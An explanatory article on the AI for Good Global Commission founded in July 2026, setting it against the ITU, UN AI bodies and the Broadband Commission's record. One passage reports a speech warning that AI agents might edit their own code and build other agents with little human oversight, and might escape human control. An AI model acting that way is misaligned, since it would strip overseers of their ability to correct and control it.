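# The AI for Good Global Commission: its founding announcement and mandate, July 2026

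## The ITU and the UN's work on AI before July 2026

The AI for Good Global Commission is a group of 44 political leaders, company executives and heads of international organisations. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is vice-chair. The three announced it on 2 July 2026. Its stated purpose is to find practical ways to strengthen trust in artificial intelligence (AI), widen access to it and apply it to global problems. The Commission first met a few days later in Geneva, at the ITU's annual AI for Good Global Summit, as the ITU reported in *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

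The Commission took its name, vice-chair and first meeting place from the ITU, so answering most questions about what it can do requires looking at that agency and the AI bodies the UN already had.

### What the ITU is and what it can decide

The ITU is the UN's specialised agency for digital technologies. It dates from 1865, the age of the telegraph, and has 194 member states. Unusually for a UN agency, it also accepts companies as members. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations belong to it.

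States and companies have different rights in the ITU. Its constitution gives each member state one vote at the plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years to set policy and spending limits and elect the secretary-general. A smaller council of states governs the ITU between conferences. A company usually joins as a "sector member" of one or more of the ITU's three branches, which deal with radio, technical standards and development. Sector members can provide chairs for technical meetings and help adopt technical recommendations, but they cannot vote at the plenipotentiary conference.

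Members also pay a yearly fee, which for a sector member can reach 30,000 Swiss francs or more, according to ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law. An associate, which may join only one technical study group, pays over 10,000, and a university pays about 4,000. ECNL considers these fees very high, if not prohibitive, for civil society groups, though a telecoms company can easily afford them.

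The ITU's strongest power is over the radio spectrum. It allocates frequency bands to different uses and registers frequencies and satellite orbits so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The Radio Regulations, which set the rules for this, are a treaty that binds every member state, and the ITU holds a world conference every three to four years to revise them. A second treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, is also binding.

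The ITU has over 4,000 technical standards in force, on subjects from dial-up modems to cloud computing. They are voluntary, but the ITU says most states and companies follow them because the standards are good and because networks that share them can connect to each other.

Neither power gives the ITU authority over AI. The binding treaties cover telecommunications, and a standard on AI would be voluntary, like one on modems. The member states adopted their first resolution specifically on AI, Resolution 214, at their 2022 conference in Bucharest. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022) directs the ITU to study AI as it relates to telecommunications, to share information and train people, and to help build the networks that AI needs. It also directs the secretary-general to keep working with other UN agencies through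 AI for Good. It does not give the ITU power to set rules for AI developers, inspect their models or penalise anyone.

Some of those involved wanted a narrow text. USCIB, an American business association, had been wary of any ITU involvement in AI because it thought badly scoped policy could stifle innovation. It supported a text about using AI to make networks more efficient.

### AI for Good

The summit began before the resolution. From 7 to 9 June 2017, the ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for inventors, brought AI researchers, companies and aid officials to Geneva, with 20 other UN agencies as partners. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), they met to discuss how AI could help with poverty, hunger, education and health care, and how to keep its development safe and ethical.

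The first summit drew 499 people from 93 countries. Of these, 43% came from industry and 9% from governments, according to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit*, a set of slides for the following year's event. The slides also list two aims for 2018. The first was to find practical applications of AI that would speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set themselves for 2030. The second was to develop strategies for trusted, safe and inclusive AI with equitable access to its benefits. The ITU was therefore already familiar with the Commission's 2026 agenda, which had the headings AI Trust, AI Access and AI Impact.

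In May 2026 ITU (2026) showed its council how attendance had grown:

| Year | People attending in person |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 500 |
| 2018 | 700 |
| 2019 | 2,000 |
| 2020–2022 | none (online during the pandemic) |
| 2023 | 2,500 |
| 2024 | 5,000 |
| 2025 | 11,000 |

The last figure probably overstates the summit's attendance. The ITU's *Geneva becomes world’s capital of AI in July* (2026) gives the same 11,000 people, from 169 countries, as the combined attendance of the summit and a second set of UN meetings held around it. Part of the increase from 5,000 may therefore come from counting two events as one. The 2026 total, over 12,000 people from 177 countries, is also a combined figure.

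By then the summit had become a large trade fair as well as a conference. The 2026 programme included more than 100 demonstrations, and for the first time most visitors from outside government, the UN and civil society had to pay. The top sponsors were Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The ITU's slides in May listed Benioff and executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare as speakers. Company chiefs could speak, sponsor or exhibit at the summit, but this did not give them a continuing role after it ended.

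### WSIS and the multistakeholder principle

The second set of meetings in those joint figures belongs to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 on how to spread the benefits of the internet and who should have a say in running it. A yearly WSIS Forum in Geneva continues that work.

Its most lasting product is the idea that governments should develop the information society together with other groups. In the Geneva declaration of 2003, on the ITU's website, governments agreed that companies, civil society and international organisations share an important role and responsibility in this work. The UN calls a body that works this way "multistakeholder", and academics and technical experts usually take part as well.

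The word implies more equality among the groups than they have. The ITU's round-up of the 2003 summit describes policy authority over the internet as the sovereign right of states. It says that companies keep an important role in the internet's development and that civil society has one "especially at community level". Later UN texts keep this distinction with the stock phrase "respective roles and responsibilities".

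The ITU's members apply the principle unevenly. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group, reported in *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* that attempts to open discussions of internet policy to more participants failed at that year's Bucharest conference. USCIB, a business group, reported that member states stopped short of opening the council's working group on the internet to sector members. A company that paid its fees and helped write a video coding standard could therefore still be excluded when governments discussed internet policy.

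At the principle's twenty-year review in December 2025, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed it and gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual multistakeholder meeting, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. The Assembly also asked for a plan to join up the WSIS work with a newer UN agreement on digital policy and to avoid "duplication", as quoted by the ITU. Member states therefore already thought the UN's digital processes were at risk of overlapping half a year before the Commission appeared.

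### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

That newer agreement is the *Global Digital Compact*, which UN member states adopted in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader document, the Pact for the Future. It has five objectives, the first of which includes connecting the 2.6 billion people then without internet access. The fifth, on AI, commits states to create a scientific panel within the UN to assess the technology's effects, risks and opportunities, and a regular UN dialogue on how to govern it. The compact does not cover military uses. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington writes that the idea of a panel came from an advisory body on AI that the UN Secretary-General had convened.

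The Compact left open who would sit on the panel and what the dialogue would do. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those questions. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It passed without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's records. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, speaking jointly with China, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but still wanted serious help building AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

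The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their term. The Scientific Panel summarizes existing studies in one report a year and does no original research. The report should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it should give governments evidence without telling them what to do. The panel may also publish shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution sets no timetable for the panel's meetings. The panel's co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, may update the Assembly up to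 twice a year.

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), where the Scientific Panel presents its report. The Global Dialogue is a meeting with no fixed membership. All governments can attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society, though one segment is for senior government representatives. It takes place once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is held alongside another UN event to save money and travel. Topics include safety, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules.

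The only outcome of the first session is a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. Those will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where states may also decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue continue.

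### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The consensus of August 2025 ended on 12 February 2026, when the list of 40 names came before the Assembly and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. No vote was recorded for the other 72 of the UN's 193 members.

The US representative called the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Spain, speaking for the resolution's two sponsors, replied that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways no state can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77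 and China, regretted that there had been a vote. Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

The vote was 117 to 2, and the Scientific Panel started work despite the opposition. But one of the two votes against came from the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, and the panel's evidence may carry less weight there because Washington rejects the panel. The United States objected to UN governance of AI but not to the ITU's summit, or at least not to its exhibition, since the slides from May list a US pavilion as well as a Chinese one.

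The Scientific Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Some members work in industry, such as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, but they serve as individual experts, not as company representatives. About a week before the Global Dialogue opened, the panel published a preliminary report in which it warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the ITU press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

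### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue was ceremonially launched in New York in September 2025 and held its first working session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the main days of the AI for Good summit. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, were co-chairs. More than 4,200 people from over 170 countries took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

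Six months of consultation came first and brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. This split is also relevant to the Commission. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

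The ITU shares the Global Dialogue's secretariat with UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and two offices in the UN Secretariat. The ITU and UNESCO handled coordination for the first session. Bogdan-Martin's agency was therefore helping to run the governments' forum in the same weeks that she was preparing to announce her own commission.

By the eve of that announcement, the UN had an expert body to assess the evidence on AI, which had just published its first findings. It also had a forum for every government, due to open within days. Company heads could send the forum their views, attend it, or speak at the summit that followed, but no UN body on AI gave them a standing seat beside heads of state. The Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which the ITU ran with UNESCO, had given company heads such a seat on internet access since 2010.

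## The Broadband Commission, 2010 to 2025

In May 2010 the ITU and UNESCO founded the Broadband Commission to promote fast internet connections as a tool for development. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN Secretary-General, had called on the UN to do more towards the Millennium Development Goals, its anti-poverty targets for 2015, according to ITU's *Updates on the activities of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development* (2025). The financial crisis of 2007–8 also played a part. Many governments had put broadband into their stimulus plans, believing it would help their economies recover, according to ITU and UNESCO's *The State of Broadband* (2025).

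The AI for Good Global Commission names the Broadband Commission as its model. The Broadband Commission could not pass rules and had little power to fund networks, so its fifteen-year record is the best available evidence of what presidents, company heads and agency chiefs can achieve by meeting and making recommendations.

### Leaders and members

Kagame was a co-chair from the start, alongside Carlos Slim Helú, the Mexican telecoms billionaire. The heads of the ITU and UNESCO were co-vice-chairs. Two of the three people who lead the new Commission, Kagame and Bogdan-Martin, held much the same posts on the Broadband Commission.

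According to the Broadband Commission's website, about 50 commissioners served at a time, and more than 170 in total. Of the 47 people that ITU and UNESCO listed in June 2025, 16 came from telecoms operators, satellite companies or equipment makers, including Verizon, Orange, MTN and Huawei. Counting Slim, there were 17, and two more commissioners came from industry associations. Only six represented governments or national regulators, and only Kagame and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, led a country. Most of the others headed international organisations such as UNICEF and the World Health Organization. A few came from universities, foundations and charities.

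This mix made sense for most of the Broadband Commission's work. A telecoms operator gains customers when more people go online, so its commercial interest matched the official goal. The two could conflict over prices, since cheaper broadband can reduce the operator's margin.

### Reports, working groups and meetings

The Commission's main product was an annual report, *The State of Broadband*, which tracked progress and made recommendations that members agreed by consensus. Commissioners and their organisations contributed material. The 2025 edition does not attribute its views to any single organisation or individual, so a company could contribute without committing itself to anything in the report.

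Thirty-six working groups took on narrower subjects. A late one, on data governance, illustrates their pace. It started in spring 2024 with UNESCO, the ITU, the UN Development Programme and the African Union Commission as co-chairs. In July 2025 it issued a non-binding toolkit for governments on why and how to govern data, who should do it and by what means.

According to ITU's *Broadband Commission calls for enhanced global digital cooperation* (2024), more than 50 commissioners and representatives met in person in New York on 20 September 2024, two days before the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, and urged governments and companies to help carry it out. Carlos Jarque of América Móvil, Slim's company, stood in for him.

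Jane Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, counts more than seventy policy recommendations across fifteen *State of Broadband* reports. Munga is a fellow in the Africa programme of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. By the ITU's count, the working groups issued over 300 more recommendations. Neither count shows how many recommendations governments or companies acted on.

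The most concrete result that both Munga and the ITU cite is Giga, a joint UNICEF and ITU project to connect schools to the internet. Munga writes that the Broadband Commission "seeded" Giga, and the ITU calls the commission "instrumental in catalyzing" both Giga and EQUALS, a partnership on women's access to technology. Neither describes what the commission did to get Giga started, so it is hard to judge how much of the credit it deserves.

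### The seven targets for 2025

The Broadband Commission set its first four "advocacy targets" in 2011, added one on gender equality in 2013 and expanded the list to seven in 2018. That year it also lowered its target for the maximum price of a basic connection from 5% of average income to 2%. ISPreview's *ITU and UNESCO See Steady Progress on Global Broadband Targets* (2018) called the targets "soft political targets" because the Commission had limited means to fund or deliver them.

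The wording of the targets below follows the Broadband Commission's *Achieving the 2025 Advocacy Targets*. The targets for internet use and prices have 2025 results because the ITU publishes those figures every year. These results come from the ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) and *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025). The other results are older and come from a Broadband Commission guide (2024).

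| Target, "by 2025" | Latest figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All countries to have "a funded National Broadband Plan (NBP) or strategy", or else to "include broadband in their Universal Access and Service (UAS) Definition" | 155 countries had a plan or similar document in 2022, down from 165 in 2021 | Missed on the latest count |
| 2. In low- and middle-income countries, "entry-level broadband services should be made affordable", at "less than 2% of monthly Gross National Income (GNI) per capita" | 54 of these economies, about four in ten, met it for mobile or fixed broadband in 2025 | Missed |
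| 3. "Broadband-Internet user penetration should reach" 75% worldwide, 65% in low- and middle-income countries and 35% in least developed countries | 74%, about 69% and 34% in 2025 | One part met, two narrowly missed |
| 4. 60% of young people and adults to have "at least a minimum level of proficiency in sustainable digital skills" | Only 83 countries supply data, rarely on every skill | Unknown |
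| 5. "40% of the world's population should be using digital financial services" | 64% of people aged 15 and over made or received digital payments in 2021 | Met |
| 6. "Improve connectivity of micro-, small- and medium sized enterprises (MSMEs) by 50%, by sector" | Most poorer countries have no usable figures | Unknown |
| 7. "Gender equality should be achieved across all targets" | 77% of men and 71% of women were online in 2025 | Missed |

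The Broadband Commission's sponsors, ITU and UNESCO, assessed the price target more favorably. They wrote in June 2025 that the world had achieved it for mobile broadband "at the global level". The median price worldwide was 1.4% of average income in 2025, below the 2% target. But the target was for low- and middle-income countries, and the worldwide median includes high-income ones. According to the ITU, a subscriber in a low-income country spends about 22 times as large a share of income on mobile broadband as one in a high-income country. In the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, the median price was still 6.1% of average income in 2026 (ITU, 2026), about three times the target.

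The number of low- and middle-income economies that met the price target in at least one form also fell, from 62 in 2023 to 54 in 2025. Some may have left the group by becoming high-income, so the drop does not necessarily mean broadband became less affordable.

Digital finance is the one clear success, but it is less impressive than it looks. Use tripled in about three years, from the 21.4% of adults given in the 2018 report to 64%, probably in part because the definition was broadened. The target also covers the whole population, while the later figure leaves out children. About three-quarters of the world's people are 15 or over, so 64% of them is roughly 48% of everyone, which is still above the target.

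The Broadband Commission could not tell whether it had met two of its targets because it chose them without the data to measure them. One was a 50% improvement in small firms' connectivity, which can't be measured without a starting figure, and most poorer countries had none. The other was for skills, and the partial data suggest that the Commission missed it. In the median country, 56% of people had basic information skills, 34% had safety skills and 25% could create digital content, all below the 60% target.

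### How many people are online

Target 3 has the best data and a starting point. The Broadband Commission's 2018 figures, as ISPreview reported them, compare with 2025 as follows:

| Share of people online | Reported in 2018 | Target | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 48% | 75% | 74% |
| Low- and middle-income countries | 41.3% | 65% | about 69% |
| Least developed countries | 17.5% | 35% | 34% |

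The target required the worldwide share to rise by 27 percentage points. It rose by 26, leaving a shortfall of about 80 million people. In the least developed countries, the share had to double, a rise of 17.5 points, and it rose by 16.5.

The 2025 figure for the middle row has to be calculated. The ITU estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline that year, 96% of them in low- and middle-income countries. That is about 2.1 billion of those countries' roughly 6.8 billion people, so 31% were offline and 69% were online. The 2018 starting figure is for "developing countries", a slightly different group, but the target was almost certainly met.

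Missing the target by one point means little, because the ITU revises its estimates every year. The Broadband Commission (2022) estimated that 36% of people in the least developed countries used the internet, which was already above the target. The ITU's 2025 figure was 34%, even though internet use there had been growing, so the earlier estimate must have been more than two points too high. The 2025 figure could be just as far off. The ITU also counts anyone who uses the internet, while the target refers to broadband users.

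The share of the world's population online passed 75% a year later than targeted. In November 2026 the ITU estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76%, were online and 2 billion were not. Internet use was 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones.

### Kagame's and Munga's assessments

At the new Commission's launch event in Geneva on 8 July 2026, Kagame said the Broadband Commission had "actually delivered results" because every continent had gained more connectivity, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Benioff hoped the new Commission would have a similar impact. Paul Budde, a telecoms consultant who took part in the early work, calls the Broadband Commission one of the most effective platforms for spreading the benefits of digital technology.

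Munga is more critical. She writes that the Broadband Commission missed several of its more ambitious targets, and draws the lesson that "advocacy does not always translate into target attainment". Her main example is Target 3, which she says has not been met, especially in Africa, where just 36% of people use the internet.

Kagame is right that connectivity rose, and Munga is right that the Broadband Commission missed targets. But her example is weak, because the Commission set no target for Africa, and internet use came within about a point of the targets the Commission did set for it. The price target would have been a better example. About six in ten low- and middle-income economies missed it, and the operators and regulators among the commissioners could directly affect prices.

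### What the Broadband Commission caused

Kagame's argument has a bigger problem. Connectivity could have risen just as much if the Broadband Commission had never existed.

The share of the world's population online was already rising before 2010. The ITU's yearly series, reproduced by the blog Mr Branding (2025), puts it at 15.6% in 2005 and 22.8% in 2008, a gain of 2.4 percentage points a year. The average gain from 2008 to 2025 was somewhat higher, at 3.0 points a year, but there are explanations for this other than the Commission. The biggest yearly jump since 2016, from 53.9% to 60.1%, came in 2020, when the pandemic pushed work and school online.

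Mobile operators were also building networks. In 2014 about half of Africans (excluding the Mediterranean countries) lived beyond the reach of mobile broadband. The figure was 25% in 2019 and is now 9% for the continent, according to data from the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, in allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Several companies that run African networks, such as MTN, Vodacom, Orange and Airtel, had seats on the Broadband Commission, but they would presumably have built most of these networks anyway to win customers.

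The Broadband Commission may still have helped if its recommendations persuaded governments to write broadband plans or cut import duties on equipment, since operators might then have built sooner or charged less. To show this, a researcher would need to find governments that changed policy because of the advice and compare them with similar countries that did not. National broadband plans are an obvious place to look, since they were the subject of Target 1 and are within a government's control. The number of countries with a plan offers little evidence that the Commission helped. It was 159 in 2018, 165 in 2021 and 155 in 2022, when some governments let old plans expire.

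Most of the favourable assessments come from people and organisations with a stake in the Broadband Commission. Kagame chaired it, Budde helped in its early days, and the ITU and UNESCO ran it. Munga writes from outside, but she compares results with targets and does not try to estimate the Commission's effect. The ITU and UNESCO claim fairly little in their 2025 report. They credit network operators and others with fifteen years of growth, and hope that the Commission's work "continues to raise awareness".

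Awareness has value, but it may matter less for people who are still offline. Networks now cover 92% of Africans, yet only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. The ITU's figure is higher, at 36%, because it also counts people who go online in other ways. The GSMA partly blames expensive handsets and poor digital skills. The Broadband Commission had a skills target but could not measure it, and its price target covered the connection but not the phone.

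### How it ended

Munga writes that the Broadband Commission "concluded in 2025". A notice of 20 February 2026 on the Broadband Commission's website indirectly supports this by giving the body's dates as 2010–2025 and thanking the commissioners, donors and secretariat. But it describes only the targets as having expired, at the end of 2025, and does not mention a decision by the ITU and UNESCO to dissolve the body.

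In a speech five years before the UN's 2030 development deadline, Paul Kagame called for a next phase of the Broadband Commission to "accelerate and finish what we have started". Instead, according to its notice, the Commission is passing some of its work to existing projects, including Giga, EQUALS and Partner2Connect, an ITU coalition on connectivity. The notice names no successor. The AI for Good Global Commission replaces the Broadband Commission only in form, since it has two of the same leaders and the same sort of membership but a different subject.

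The ITU continued to measure countries against one of the commission's targets, the 2% price ceiling, after the commission ended. In November 2026 it called the ceiling "widely recognized" and reported that small island states and landlocked developing countries had met it for mobile broadband for the first time.

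## The announcement of 2 July 2026 and the mandate

The American news site Axios first reported the story in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* on 1 July 2026, a day before the official announcement, which the organisers had shared with the site in advance. The article gave 8 July as the date of the first meeting.

The ITU and Salesforce published the announcement on 2 July. Salesforce's version, *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), lists all 44 founding members. The day before, Axios had counted a Saudi policymaker among the members, but the official list has nobody from the Saudi government.

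On 8 July Kagame and Benioff marked the launch with a public conversation in Geneva, moderated by Bogdan-Martin, and the three then led the first meeting. The AI for Good summit formally opened the same day, according to ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026).

Sources disagree about when the Commission was launched. In Umunota's *Kagame launches global AI commission* (2026), a Rwandan news report, Kagame "officially launched" it on Wednesday 8 July. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* also places the launch after the Global Dialogue, which ended on 7 July. Both refer to the ceremony. 2 July is a better founding date, because by then the leaders had announced the Commission under its own name and published its membership.

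### What the three founders said

Benioff gave the most detail. He told Axios on 1 July that AI was the most profound technological transition in history and that values had to guide every step of it. He said the Commission would bring together people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy or represent communities. Its first meeting would look at where its members could act together, and he named AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and the use of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response.

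The statements of 2 July were more general. Benioff said the promise of AI rested on its opportunities for economic growth and on trust. Kagame spoke of a responsibility to use technology for good, and asked for joint work to reduce inequality and let more citizens benefit. Bogdan-Martin said no organisation alone could make AI serve all humanity.

On 8 July, Paul Kagame said the Commission's mission is to ensure that the changes AI brings do not "widen existing divisions". He added that whatever the members agree on should lead to practical results.

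Axios doubted that the group could agree on concrete goals, since governments disagree widely on how to regulate AI and some want more control over their own technology. It also expected "responsible AI" to be harder to apply inside individual companies than to endorse in Geneva. It thought the Commission might be most successful at bringing AI to people without internet access. This seems a fair guess, since few governments oppose wider access and they had put capacity-building first in the consultations before the Global Dialogue.

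### Three versions of the mission

The wording of the mission differs between the announcement, the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* (a founding paper of about 400 words), and the *About the Commission* page on its website. All three promise to help find "practical pathways", but toward different aims.

| Text | Aims |
|---|---|
| Announcement of 2 July | "strengthen trust, expand access and unlock AI's potential to solve real-world challenges" |
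| Strategic Overview | "strengthen trust, support responsible innovation, and enhance human capability" |
| *About the Commission* | "strengthen trust, support responsible innovation, and deliver broad-based economic and social benefits" |

The website's home page repeats the Strategic Overview's version, so the site has two mission statements at once.

Only trust appears in all three texts. The announcement also includes access, calling bridging digital divides a key focus, but the other two texts have "responsible innovation" instead. This makes the mission harder to check. If a commission promises access, anyone can see whether it has failed by counting how many people are online or how many schools have computers. It is much less clear what would count as failing to support responsible innovation.

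The founders were probably still interested in access. The Strategic Overview includes access to infrastructure among its topics, and the website lists AI Access as one of three focus areas, alongside AI Trust and AI Impact. These headings follow the announcement more closely than they follow the mission statement on the same page.

The final aim also changes. Solving "real-world challenges" suggests projects on problems such as disease or hunger. "Human capability" is about what people can do for themselves, which fits the Strategic Overview's focus on learning and judgement. "Broad-based" benefits concern who gains from AI, and this wording is the closest to Kagame's remarks on inequality.

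Trust is an ambiguous goal because a company can win it by making its AI more reliable or by advertising, and people may trust a system that does not deserve it. The website's heading for this focus area, "Promoting public trust through responsible AI", suggests that the founders mean trust that companies have earned. But none of the three texts includes a test of whether a company has earned it.

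None of them contains a number or a deadline either. The Broadband Commission adopted its first targets in 2011, the year after its founding, so it is too early to conclude much from this.

The *About the Commission* page has changed since the launch. It at first listed civil society among the groups that the Commission brings together. A later version lists only government, business and international institutions, and adds that more commissioners are set to join.

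### The questions the Commission is to study

The Strategic Overview has the fullest account of what the Commission should work on. It is undated, and the "2022/04" in its web address is just the name of a folder on the site. The text mentions the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, whose terms the UN settled only in August 2025, so the founders must have written it after that.

The first topic is how "people, data, digital applications and AI agents work together across the AI value chain". An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with some independence, such as booking travel or writing software. The value chain runs from chips and data centres, through AI models, to the products people use. One practical problem is deciding who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. In a hospital, the fault could lie with the company that trained the model, the company that built the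 product or the hospital that bought it.

The ITU is already working on the related problem of telling agents apart. In *Together for AI for Good*, her speech at the summit on 8 July, Bogdan-Martin (2026) pointed out that agents in hospitals and banks have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers. She said the ITU was bringing experts together to write standards for identifying agents.

This topic is also very close to what Salesforce sells. At the foot of the announcement, Salesforce describes its business as "integrating humans, agents, apps, and data on a trusted, unified platform". The Strategic Overview lists the same four elements. This does not prove that Salesforce wrote the sentence, since the paper names no author and any new body on AI would have good reason to study agents in 2026. But a co-chair has a commercial interest in the first topic on the list, and the founding documents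 contain no rule on conflicts of interest. Members of the Scientific Panel, by contrast, must disclose theirs.

The next item is the potential and limits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. The paper does not specify the limits, but it mentions one likely cause of trouble, a lack of reliable data in many languages. In her speech, Bogdan-Martin gave the example of a pregnant woman who asks a popular chatbot about swollen legs. If she asks in English, she would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. If she asks in Kiswahili, she might get a different answer, or even be told not to worry.

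Her example also shows that the remedy does not have to come from a large company. Israel Adegoke, a young engineer in Lagos, built a speech recognition system for Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices. His language model for health questionnaires won a competition run by the ITU and Zindi, a platform for such contests.

Another topic is "workforce readiness", which suggests training people to work with AI and does not obviously cover people who lose their jobs to it. The ITU already offers training through its AI Skills Coalition, which Bogdan-Martin said has 70 partners and more than 200 courses in 13 languages. The Commission would have to add to this, perhaps with money or places for trainees in its members' companies.

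The paper also mentions the choices involved in "balancing rapid innovation with transparency and accountability". This wording implies that these goals conflict, and they sometimes do, because outside checks take time. But a bank or hospital may adopt a product sooner if it knows who will answer for mistakes. The Commission's emphasis on trust depends partly on the idea that accountability can speed adoption.

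Another question is how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can afford them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's computing power, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. All four have an executive on the Commission. These executives know the subject very well, but they would also help decide whether their own companies' position is a problem. The question as worded doesn't cover how concentration affects prices, competition or political power.

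Most specifically, the Commission is to consider how reliance on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) could influence the judgement, learning and resilience of people, especially the young. The paper leaves open whether this influence is bad. A pupil will probably learn less by having a chatbot write every essay, but may learn more by using it as a tutor. Bogdan-Martin was more openly worried, saying that young people should learn AI's risks and limits, and when to refuse to hand over decisions "that must stay human".

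The Commission will use international data, scientific research and lessons from earlier technologies as evidence. The Strategic Overview gives policies for managing social media platforms as an example of such lessons. The *About the Commission* page has almost the same sentence without the example.

### Risks missing from the list

The Strategic Overview does not mention people losing control of AI systems, or criminals using them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also does not mention surveillance, discrimination, military use or electricity consumption. The words "safety" and "human rights" do not appear in the Overview, the announcement or the *About the Commission* page, although Benioff had spoken to Axios about "trust and safety" the day before the announcement.

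Bogdan-Martin raised several of these subjects in a speech six days later. She said that electricity use was on track to more than double by 2030, that AI was testing the resilience of security networks, and that agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She also said some had warned that the next AI system could be the last that people can control. She mentioned the Commission once, near the end, as a reason for hope, and did not ask it to deal with any of these dangers.

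The gaps may mean little, because the paper is short and its list of topics is open-ended. The list includes how societies should respond to "unintended consequences or negative outcomes", which could cover almost any harm. The Scientific Panel already assesses AI's risks. Military uses are also outside the Global Digital Compact, so their absence here is unsurprising.

Even so, the founders included the effect of chatbots on learning and chose not to name loss of control. The question about negative outcomes is also about responding to harm, but some of the omitted risks would need action beforehand. The Commission includes executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which build or sell some of the most capable AI systems. If the commissioners do take up these risks, those executives could tell them things that few governments know.

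### Leadership and terms

Kagame, from government, and Benioff, from business, co-chair the Commission. The Strategic Overview calls Bogdan-Martin "Permanent Vice-Chair", which the announcement and the website shorten to "Vice-Chair". The ITU provides the secretariat.

The co-chairs may change, since they will serve "an initial term", according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. The founding documents do not give the length of that term or mention a limit on reappointment. They set no term for the other commissioners and do not specify how members join, leave or lose their seats. The Broadband Commission's precedent does not suggest regular turnover, since Kagame co-chaired it from beginning to end.

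It is also unclear whether "permanent" refers to Bogdan-Martin or to her office. If it refers to the office, the seat passes to whoever leads the ITU. Member states were due to hold the next election for that post in Doha in November 2026.

The ITU has a stronger position than it had on the Broadband Commission, where it shared the vice-chair with its co-founder, UNESCO. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, is an ordinary member of the new Commission. The members plan to meet once a year, and presidents and chief executives have little time in between, so the ITU's staff will probably do most of the drafting and follow-up.

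### Who authorised it

Journalists have described the Commission's origins in several ways. Axios described it as a body that the UN and the ITU were convening. A Rwandan report carried by allAfrica on 7 July called it a United Nations initiative established under the ITU. A second report a day later said that the ITU had established it. The announcement credits the launch to Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin but does not name a founding institution.

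None of the founding documents cites a UN General Assembly resolution or a decision by the ITU's member states. By contrast, governments created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325.

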